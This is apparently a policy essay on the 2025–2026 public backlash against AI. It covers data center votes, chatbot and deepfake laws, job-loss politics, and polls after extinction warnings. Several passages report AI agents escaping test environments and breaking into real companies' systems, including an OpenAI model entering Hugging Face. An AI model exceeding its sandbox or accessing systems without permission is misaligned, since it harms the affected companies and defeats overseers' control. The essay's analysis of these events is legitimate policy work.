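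Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed a data center in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear plant. People often object to any large facility near their homes, as residents did to nuclear plants, but the gap suggests that something about data centers makes people object to them more than to an ordinary industrial site. One difference is that a nuclear plant supplies electricity, while a data center uses it and creates few permanent jobs. The Harwood result is also evidence against a general hostility to industry, but it is weak evidence because it comes from 430 voters in a small town.

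Distrust of officials appears in nearly every local account. In TrueDot's poll, 28% said politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the data centers themselves. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, banned data centers by two to one and recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, for approving one for Meta. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), residents of East Whiteland, Pennsylvania, collected at least 500 signatures for a ballot question that would enlarge the township board from three members to five, largely because of how the board had handled a data center. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Up and down the ballot, data centers are becoming a motivating issue* cites nondisclosure agreements as one reason opposition crosses party lines. Distrust seems to have made people angrier about data centers without making them eager to vote on every large development.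 Grove City, Ohio, passed a requirement for such votes with only 55%.

The national swing to the Democrats, who won both houses of Congress, can't explain the local votes. In Morgan County, Illinois, which usually votes Republican, 88% of voters backed restrictions, and in the liberal city of Alhambra, California, 83% backed a ban. In the CBS poll, 62% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats opposed a data center in their community.

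It is harder to say whether data centers helped cause the swing. The Massachusetts researchers suggest that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have hurt them. Politico found that 41% of people would be less likely to support a Republican who favored a nearby data center, and 39% said the same of a Democrat, so the penalty hardly depended on party. Yet Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa after halting new grid connections, and Mike Rogers lost Michigan's Senate race after supporting a pause. Voters may not have believed them or may have cared more about prices. In October, 46% of Americans did not know where their House candidate stood on data centers.

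### Ireland and the Netherlands

Ireland's disputes began earlier. In 2015 Apple announced an €850 million data center near Athenry, in County Galway. Many local people wanted it and marched in support, but two residents challenged the planning permission in court, and Apple gave up in 2018 after three years of delay. By 2023 data centers used 21% of the country's metered electricity, more than all its urban households. By then the grid operator had largely stopped connecting new data centers around Dublin. When councillors in South Dublin voted in 2022 to ban new data centers, the national government overruled them.

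Irish residents can object to a planning application and go to court, but unlike people in many Ohio towns, they can't force a binding local vote. The main arguments in Ireland have been about the grid and national climate targets, and the grid operator did more to slow construction than any local campaign.

The dispute in the Dutch town of Zeewolde was closer to the American pattern. The town council approved a very large data center for Meta in December 2021. Three months later, a local party that opposed the project won the most votes in the town's elections, and Meta dropped its plans that summer. All of these disputes began before the release of ChatGPT, when few people associated data centers with AI, so a large building's demands for land and power were enough to provoke opposition.

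## Lawsuits and laws on chatbots, deepfakes and jobs

A town can vote to block a data center, but it can't vote to keep its teenagers off a chatbot. People with complaints about AI other than data centers have mostly gone to courts and legislatures. Parents accuse chatbot companies of harming their children. Women and girls have found their faces in sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures or videos made with AI. Workers say AI is taking their jobs or soon will. Polls find that worry about jobs is the most widespread of the three, but it has produced the fewest binding rules.

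The table gives the time from an early, widely reported case to a law. Choosing each starting date required judgment, so some complaints have more than one row.

| Complaint | Early case | Law | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and children | A Florida mother's lawsuit, October 2024 | New York, May 2025 | 7 |
| Chatbots, counting from an adult's death | A Belgian man's suicide, March 2023 | New York, May 2025 | 26 |
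| Sexual deepfakes, first state law | Actresses' faces in pornography, December 2017 | Virginia, March 2019 | 15 |
| Sexual deepfakes, federal law | The same | Take It Down Act, May 2025 | 89 |
| Sexual deepfakes of schoolgirls | Two high schools, October 2023 | Take It Down Act, May 2025 | 19 |
| Jobs | The screenwriters' strike, May 2023 | New York, December 2024 | 19 |

The months alone don't indicate how broad a law is. The last two rows both show 19, but the Take It Down Act applies nationwide, while the New York law on jobs protects only state employees, by limiting how agencies can use AI to cut their hours or duties.

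### Chatbots and children

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intimate conversations with a character on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and the company announced new protections for minors the same day. A year later it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations. In January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no jury ruled on her claims.

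One of Garcia's lawyers, Matthew Bergman, had represented asbestos victims before he began suing social media companies over the design of their apps. Garcia made the same kind of claim, that the product was defective. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the suit go ahead and declined, for the time being, to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech. Parents suing social networks had waited many years for a similar ruling.

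On August 26, 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died that April, sued OpenAI. They had found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. The company introduced parental controls about a month after the suit. In court it denied responsibility and argued that he had broken its terms of use.

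Saved conversations make this harm unusually easy to identify and to blame on someone. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father whose 15-year-old son died, said the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of the boy's sessions with ChatGPT, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026). But a transcript can't show whether a child would have lived without the chatbot, since unhappy teenagers may be the most likely to confide in one. Companies also dispute responsibility for other harms. In a suit over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

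Legislators acted before the courts had settled this. New York passed its law on companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, three months before the Raines sued. It requires companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a broader law that October. It adds a reminder every three hours for users the company knows are minors, and it lets injured people sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The same day, he vetoed a stricter bill that could have barred children from many companion chatbots.

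By September 2026 twelve states had laws on companion chatbots, but only those of New York, California and Hawaii were in force (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). All twelve require disclosure and a plan for users in crisis, and ten add protections for minors, such as blocking sexual material. Connecticut's law forbids a company to offer minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful exchanges.

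The newest laws regulate the product more directly. In September California required developers to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom also approved limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). In October New York banned a dozen "unsafe" features for users under 18, starting in January 2027. Chatbots may not flatter children, encourage secrecy or suggest that they have emotions, and the state can seek to shut down one that does. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a data-protection nonprofit, told the Associated Press, whose story ABC News carried, that several of the categories were broadly worded or undefined, leaving it unclear where ordinary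 conversation stops and banned behavior starts.

The lawsuits also multiplied. In one week of October 2026, eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs sued OpenAI, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight states used the same outside lawyers, and their filings shared long identical passages. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that had already filed a dozen cases against the company, worked with other lawyers to bring four of the private suits. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated cases in the city. The increase is evidence of legal organization as well as injury, as Felstiner and colleagues would have warned.

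The states' complaints mostly concern children and misleading promises of safety. They also cite the incident in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Iowa included a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. This is a small example of the spillover Trippenbach and colleagues hope for, in which concern about a familiar harm leads to rules that could limit a catastrophic one, though so far the states have only made allegations.

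Congress has done less. In June 2026 the House passed a package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117, but left out the duty of care that senators considered essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee then advanced four proposals, which also cover chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Even so, children's safety gets special treatment in Washington. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump told officials to propose a federal override that would leave state child-safety rules in place, but he made no such exception for laws about jobs.

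### What web searches recorded

Trippenbach and colleagues used Google Trends, which charts how often people search for a phrase, to see which warnings had interested the public. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the 2023 open letter, the one-sentence warning and the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when news of suicides linked to chatbots spread. The researchers took this as evidence that one family's loss could interest people in regulation when years of warnings had not.

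Google Trends scales its results so that the busiest point on a chart is 100. "Near zero" means few searches compared with the peak, but the actual number could still have been large. The data also can't show who searched or why. In late August, Colorado's legislature postponed its AI law in a special session, and investors announced a $100 million political fund to oppose strict AI rules. Either story could have led people to search for "AI regulation". The researchers call search data volatile and easily moved by news.

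Legislators were already acting on chatbots when few people were searching for rules on AI. New York had passed its law and California's senate had approved its bill before searches jumped. Garcia's suit, filed ten months before the jump, had no visible effect on searches. The burst of interest may have helped California's bill through its final votes in September, but the search data can't show whether it did. Searching for a subject also falls far short of demanding a policy.

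### Deepfakes

The victim of a sexual deepfake can see the evidence, and her main difficulty is getting somebody to act. In December 2017 the technology site Motherboard reported that a Reddit user was putting actresses' faces into pornographic videos. Virginia extended its law on intimate images to cover fakes in 2019, and a few other states followed, but Congress did not pass a general law.

Software then made the fakes easy to produce, and the victims became younger. In October 2023 boys made fake nude pictures of classmates at high schools in Westfield, New Jersey, and Aledo, Texas. The family of one Aledo girl, 14-year-old Elliston Berry, spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove the pictures, and succeeded only after Senator Ted Cruz intervened. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The Senate passed it without objection and the House passed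 it by 409 to 2. Trump signed it in May 2025, after his wife campaigned for it.

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, real or fake, without their consent. Since May 2026 platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC can penalize those that don't. Civil liberties groups objected that platforms would delete lawful pictures rather than check each request. Trump gave them some reason to worry when he told Congress that he planned to use the law for himself.

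The criminal part of the act took effect immediately. In spring 2026 an Ohio man who had made fake sexual images of women he knew pleaded guilty, in the first conviction under the act. The act was less useful around New Year 2026, when users of the social network X had its built-in chatbot, Grok, digitally undress women and sometimes children in photographs. The duty to remove images had not yet begun. Legislators had also written the act with Berry's case in mind, and it is aimed at people who publish images and platforms that host them rather than at companies that build the tools. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and xAI, the company behind Grok, restricted the feature.

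Regulators acted much faster on faked voices in politics. On February 8, 2024, 18 days after New Hampshire voters received calls imitating Biden's voice, the Federal Communications Commission declared that a 1991 law against artificial voices in automated calls covered AI-generated voices. It later fined the consultant responsible $6 million, although a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges. Laws against election deepfakes have met more resistance. In 2025 a federal judge struck down two that California had passed in 2024.

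South Korea acted faster than the United States on sexual deepfakes. In August 2024, reporters exposed chat groups that shared fake sexual images of students at hundreds of schools. About a month later, the National Assembly made it a crime to possess or watch such images, which extended an existing ban on making them for distribution.

### Why jobs have produced fewer rules

A plausible explanation is that hardly anyone can prove they lost a job because of AI. A laid-off worker gets no transcript, and the employer holds whatever evidence exists. A 1988 federal law requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff but does not require them to name AI as the cause.

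New York tried to fill the gap in March 2025 by adding a question to its layoff form asking whether automation was among the reasons. Nearly a year later, none of the 160 companies that had filed, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had said yes. Yet the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 American job cuts in 2025 that employers blamed on AI, around one in twenty of all announced cuts. Neither figure is a reliable count, because a company may mention AI to impress investors but leave it off a form that could bring questions from the state.

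Some of the loss may never appear as a layoff. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), economists at Stanford, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% relative to other workers. Much of that seems to come from slower hiring, and someone who never got an interview has even less evidence of harm than Daniel, the illustrator whose commissions stopped. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed that large companies report to the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, or not hired, because of AI. Their bill would create a record of the harm but would not limit it or compensate anyone for it.

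Other evidence suggests that attribution is only part of the explanation. Unions have won rules without proving that AI had displaced any particular member. After a strike of nearly five months in 2023, American screenwriters won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI and from crediting AI as a writer. East Coast dockworkers kept a ban on fully automated equipment in the contract they ratified in 2025. Las Vegas hotel workers negotiated severance pay in advance, at $2,000 per year of service, for those whose jobs technology eliminates. These rules bind employers as firmly as many laws do, but only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union.

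*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a politician's statement about AI and automation changes public support for intervention. The study surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Most read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement, which predicted that AI and automation would bring fewer jobs and worse conditions, raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and made people more likely to mention job losses as the reason. It did not make them more willing to sign a petition.

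Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces mobilization, but only the optimistic and balanced statements reduced it, each by about three points. In a smaller follow-up about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared. About 43% of participants said they would sign one of the petitions, but only about 3% did. The experiment also can't rule out that a clearer personal link would mobilize people, because a general forecast about jobs is different from learning that AI has taken your own.

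The same paper compared the Facebook posts of party leaders since 2020, and their parties' latest election programs, and found that AI and automation featured little in any of the three countries. The researchers suspect that parties are waiting because they don't know who will gain and who will lose from the technology. Parties may also see little benefit in raising the issue, since earlier research by Borwein and colleagues found that promises to protect workers won candidates less support when the threat was automation than when it was offshoring. The count of posts somewhat understates politicians' interest, because software gave each post one main topic, so a post about factory jobs that mentioned robots once would have been counted under another topic. The count also ended in November 2025, before most of the campaign advertising against data centers.

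In Deborah Stone's terms, many people may attribute job losses to AI and still see them as accidents. Most American employers can replace a worker with software without breaking any law, so even a worker who can prove this happened has no one to sue. Rules on children and sexual images also cost most businesses little, while limits on automation would affect nearly every large employer. On the day Newsom signed California's chatbot law, he vetoed a bill requiring human review when employers relied mainly on software to fire or discipline workers, because he considered its restrictions too broad. In February 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* called fear for children the most politically potent part of the backlash against AI and ranked jobs second.

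It is easier to show that AI caused a job loss where the law makes employers give reasons. In the European Union, a company planning mass redundancies must tell workers' representatives why in writing, and German works councils can negotiate compensation whatever the cause. In China, an employer must justify a dismissal that a worker challenges. In a case that Beijing authorities published in December 2025, a company said AI had taken over a worker's map-data job, and arbitrators ruled that this was not a lawful ground for firing him. These examples suggest that the difficulty of proof explains the shortage of lawsuits better than it explains the shortage of laws, since legislators can require notice, consultation or severance without establishing what AI did to any one worker.

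### What a count of bills leaves out

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) reports that nearly 100 state chatbot bills had been introduced by August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 in 37 states. These totals depend on the date and on what counts as a chatbot bill, and they don't show whether a bill would do any good. Ambrose, who works for a think tank partly funded by technology companies, argues that many of the bills merely copy ineffective social media rules such as age checks and bans.

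The number of bills is also a poor measure of what parents have won. Technology companies have been trying to write state chatbot rules that exempt some of their key products, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). A count of bills gives such a bill the same weight as one that a bereaved parent asked for, and a count of laws gives New York's short 2025 requirements the same weight as its much stricter 2026 ban.

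Bill counts are especially misleading for jobs. They include bills on biased hiring software, which don't prevent job losses, and leave out the screenwriters' and dockworkers' contracts. They would also leave out the ruling on fake voices, which took 18 days, because the commission applied an existing law, then 33 years old.

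## Polls before and after the AI warnings of September 2026

Axios observed in September 2026 that for most of 2025 and 2026 the backlash against AI had been about lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centers. That month, many members of Congress were suddenly talking about whether AI might kill everyone. This counts against the claim that concern moves only from abstract dangers to specific complaints.

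### The one-sentence warning of May 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no grievance against any company and no demand for a particular law.

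Eight days after the statement, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that his country would host an AI safety summit. The statement had much less effect on the public. On November 20 YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 43% were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 46% in April. Chance alone could produce a fall of about that size. The April figure is also an imperfect baseline, because YouGov took that poll within weeks of the open letter asking for a pause. The statement may have raised concern for a month or two, but it did not cause a large and lasting rise.

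Many Americans already agreed with the warning. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll about two weeks before the statement, 61% said AI posed a risk to humanity. But people agree with such claims easily. When YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons and 25% for an alien invasion.

Agreement did not make AI a salient issue either. Three years later, 1% or fewer of respondents still named it in Gallup's open question. A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a forum post about YouGov's 2023 poll, compared this to climate change. More than half of young people in one survey thought humanity was doomed, yet support for European green parties had not surged.

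### The summer's break-ins and a resignation

In the summer of 2026, real examples of the danger became public. Companies were using AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and some of these agents had entered computers without permission. The Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, was public by August. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

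On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic for four months, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His warning drew 142 million views on X in about a day and a half. X counts a view each time it displays a post, so the number of people who saw the warning was much smaller, and many of them were not American. The head of Anthropic's alignment science team, which works on making AI do what people intend, stayed in his job but agreed that AI could kill humanity, and put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10%.

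Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been giving similar warnings for years. Axios attributes the different response to Coxon's tone and timing. Coxon was also an insider who had given something up, like Christopher Wylie and Frances Haugen in the disputes over Facebook. And readers had just seen a summer of stories about AI agents. The Fermi 1 reactor accident made little impression in 1966, but Three Mile Island did in 1979, when the public had other ways of understanding such an accident. One resignation is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

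Politicians from both parties replied within two days. Democratic Senator Chris Murphy said the companies were racing to build a "death machine". Democratic Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for a bipartisan "kill switch" law. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly everything), arranged a briefing for senators. Republican Senator Ted Cruz, who had mostly argued for beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. A week later, Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen asked for mandatory safeguards and testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

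Heads of AI companies then called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, but President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. On November 12, nonprofits including Public Citizen asked a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models. Their suit cited the leaders' own warnings, Claims Journal reported.

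On November 18 the Center for AI Safety organized another statement, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had signed the 2023 sentence. In the terms of Felstiner and colleagues, the people who feared extinction had gone from naming a danger to blaming somebody for it, and then to claiming with the November lawsuit. The harm was as hypothetical as before, so a complaint can become specific about who is at fault while the danger stays abstract.

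### Comparing the same question before and after

A researcher can estimate an event's effect on opinion from the change in answers to a question that the same pollster asked similar people before and after it. This works only if nothing else changed opinion in between. Suppose 40% of people were worried about extinction in July, 42% in August and 48% in September. The September rise is six points, but two of those might have happened anyway, since worry also rose two points in August, so the estimated effect of September's events is about four points.

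Those four points would reflect the whole month's events, not Coxon's resignation alone. Anthropic disclosed the last of its four incidents the day after the resignation. In the same month the heads of AI companies asked for a slowdown, Trump argued against one, the governor of Texas halted new grid connections for data centers, and candidates were running advertisements about them. A poll already under way on September 8 would better isolate the effect of the resignation, because a researcher could compare people interviewed on September 7 with those interviewed on September 10. That comparison would still include any effect of Anthropic's disclosure.

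Two pollsters published figures that allow some comparison of opinion before and after September 8. The first row below is from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and its March predecessor, and the others are from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

| Question and group | Before | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life, all adults | 55% (March 2026) | 53% |
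| Concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% |

Quinnipiac's pair of polls has the shorter gap and shows no change. But Quinnipiac asked about day-to-day life, and a person can come to fear extinction from AI without expecting it to do more harm day to day. The result therefore rules out a general turn against AI in September but is weak evidence about whether fear of catastrophe rose.

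YouGov asked the right question, but its first reading is three years old, so the 19-point rise among liberals could have come at any time since, for example after Trump took office and sided with the AI industry. A YouGov poll from March 2026 suggests that much of the rise is recent. It found 41% of Americans concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, including 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans. But the wording was different, and liberals are only part of the Democratic Party. If three in ten Americans are liberals, their change by itself would raise the national figure by about six points.

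The weekly poll that YouGov runs for *The Economist* ought to be the best series for this purpose, because its two nearest readings are days from the resignation, but the population it interviewed changed. The Economist/YouGov (2026) poll covered 1,592 adult citizens in late August and 1,461 registered voters two weeks later. YouGov's article on the poll of September 18 to 21, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), reported that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

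Switching from polling all citizens to polling registered voters can by itself create an apparent trend. Suppose that eight in ten citizens are registered, and that the share who call AI's risks very serious is 15 points lower among the rest. A poll of all citizens will then come out three points lower than a poll of registered voters in the same week, so comparing August with September will show a three-point rise even if no one changed their mind. Comparing September's voters with only the registered voters in the August sample avoids this error.

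The other two series have results only from after the resignation. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults on September 24 to 28 by AP-NORC, a joint venture of the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago, but gives no earlier answers to the same questions. In early October, Reuters/Ipsos found that most voters thought the administration and Congress were taking AI's risks too lightly and wanted new rules, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). Neither poll can show that the warnings caused these opinions.

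YouGov reported in the same month that people in Britain were increasingly worried about AI. British voters had heard the warnings but were not in an American election campaign, so if concern rose by as much there, campaign advertising would be an unlikely cause of the American rise.

### False trends from mixing pollsters

The table combines polls from different companies to give a longer series on the speed of AI development. The January figures are from a Fox News poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the May figures are from YouGov (2026), and the September figures are from AP-NORC.

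| Poll in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| YouGov, May 9–11 | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The polls in the table do not form one series, because pollsters differ in how they recruit people, whether they interview them by telephone or online, and how they word the question. Worry about speed appears to rise by 12 points in the spring and fall by seven over the summer, a period that includes the loudest warnings yet. A seven-point fall is more than chance would usually produce, but differences in method could explain it. The share who thought AI was developing too slowly also went from 2% to 8%, and it is hard to believe that a month of extinction warnings made four times as many Americans want AI to speed up. Only a later figure from YouGov could show whether worry had fallen since May.

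Polls on Trump's handling of AI are also easy to misread. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, found that 19% approved and 52% disapproved. Less than two weeks later, AP-NORC found 31% approving and 67% disapproving. Much of the 12-point gap in approval arose because 29% of people in the first poll were not sure, while nearly everyone in the second chose a side. Among people with a view, approval was 27% in the first poll and 32% in the second. The two polls also covered different groups.

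Second-hand reports of polls add errors. International Business Times' *Americans Are Mostly Fearful, Not Excited, By AI Development, New Poll Shows* (2026) reported that 90% of Americans in a CNN poll were more fearful than excited. In June, Pew had found 52% more concerned than excited. A 38-point rise in three months would be one of the fastest changes ever measured on any subject, so it is far more likely that the article misread the poll or that the poll asked a different question. A Politico poll published on September 16 was also reported inconsistently. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. On the same day Common Dreams, almost certainly describing the same poll, reported that 63% "fear" that AI could end humanity, though people can think a risk is moderate without being afraid of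 it.

A wider gap between the parties is the only change that several of these polls support. In May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast. In September, AP-NORC's figures were 76% and 54%. A difference in the pollsters' methods would probably have shifted both parties, but the Democratic figure hardly changed. YouGov's figures for liberals and conservatives also suggest a widening gap. Republicans may have followed Trump, who was arguing against a slowdown at the time. Even so, when *Trump and AI* asked people to choose between safety and innovation, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans chose safety.

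### Agreement without salience

Agreement that AI could be catastrophic was high after September 8. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The phrase "could potentially" sets a low threshold for concern, and the question has no earlier result to compare it with. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, but people rated each goal separately, so the poll does not show which they would put first.

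From October 10 to 12, The Economist/YouGov asked 1,403 registered voters to name the most important problem facing the country. Inflation got 22%, presidential leadership 14% and the economy 12%. AI did not have its own category, and all the answers under "other" came to 2%, or about 28 people. As with Gallup's categories, "inflation" may include some complaints about AI, but hardly any fear of extinction. So five weeks after the resignation, catastrophic risk from AI was the main worry of at most about one voter in fifty. The polls taken around the November election ranked AI similarly low.

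Gallup's July share of under half a percent comes from a different pollster, but it is good enough to show that salience can't have risen by much. Even a fourfold rise, from 0.5% to 2%, would leave AI well behind political polarization, immigration and foreign policy. Jain had expected opinion to move quickly once voters saw an effect on their own lives, but in September they received a warning, and for most of them nothing else had changed.

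Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, talked to Ortutay and Sanders about extinction, but his main fear was that self-driving trucks would take his job. Of AI in general he said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". That feeling may be one reason why agreement goes no further, since someone who has it has little reason to make AI a voting issue. It would also have been unclear which party to vote for, since 39% of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans.

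It is not clear whether the higher agreement among liberals lasted until December. Salience had barely risen by mid-October, so there was little increase to fade. Political attention lasted longer, with the lawsuit and the second statement coming ten weeks after the resignation. Danny Hayes thought that new events and a fight between the parties could sustain coverage after a mass shooting, and AI had both in the autumn of 2026.

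### Did the incidents make the danger less abstract?

Like Birkland's focusing events, the break-ins were sudden and revealed a capacity for great harm. But a focusing event also has to reach the public and officials at about the same time, and most people in Engagious's August focus groups had never heard of the Hugging Face incident. Officials in Washington had, and Axios described the capital as already "rattled" when Coxon resigned. The incident may have been a focusing event for officials, but most voters probably learned of it later, if at all, as background to the resignation.

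In the focus groups, people who had heard about the incident found the danger easier to believe. The September polls contain weaker signs of this. Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so on their own, and 52% chose the humans and 33% the agents. The share choosing agents is not negligible, and it followed a summer of reports about agents acting on their own, but there is no spring reading to show whether it had grown. To explain what an AI catastrophe would be like, Theusch mentioned the 1984 film *The Terminator* rather than anything that had happened that summer.

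The incidents also hurt very few people. No one died, and the companies whose systems the models entered were not well-known businesses with angry customers. No AI agent frightened a town the way Three Mile Island did. That accident killed nobody either, but for a week it frightened people who lived nearby and could imagine an accident at another plant.

### What people wanted done

American politicians wrote laws on catastrophic risk before September, while hardly any voters ranked AI among their main concerns. In 2024 the California legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for dangers such as mass casualties, and to be able to shut them down. Governor Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a less demanding law, which requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents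 to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. New York passed a similar law in December 2025. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that the Energy Department test advanced models before release.

This record partly supports Leicht, who thinks precise safety rules are easier to write before the public takes an interest. It also shows a drawback, since the California version that drew little public attention dropped much of what the companies had opposed.

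After September, the public's wishes were fairly consistent but moderate. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four choices, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. Eighty-six percent supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. In a spring survey (YouGov, 2026), 75% already wanted more regulation of AI, so general support for rules had little room to rise after the warnings.

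Of the proposals politicians made in September, Van Hollen's mandatory testing is closest to what most people told Quinnipiac they wanted. Sanders's ban on superintelligence goes further, and Cruz did not say what his guardrails would require.
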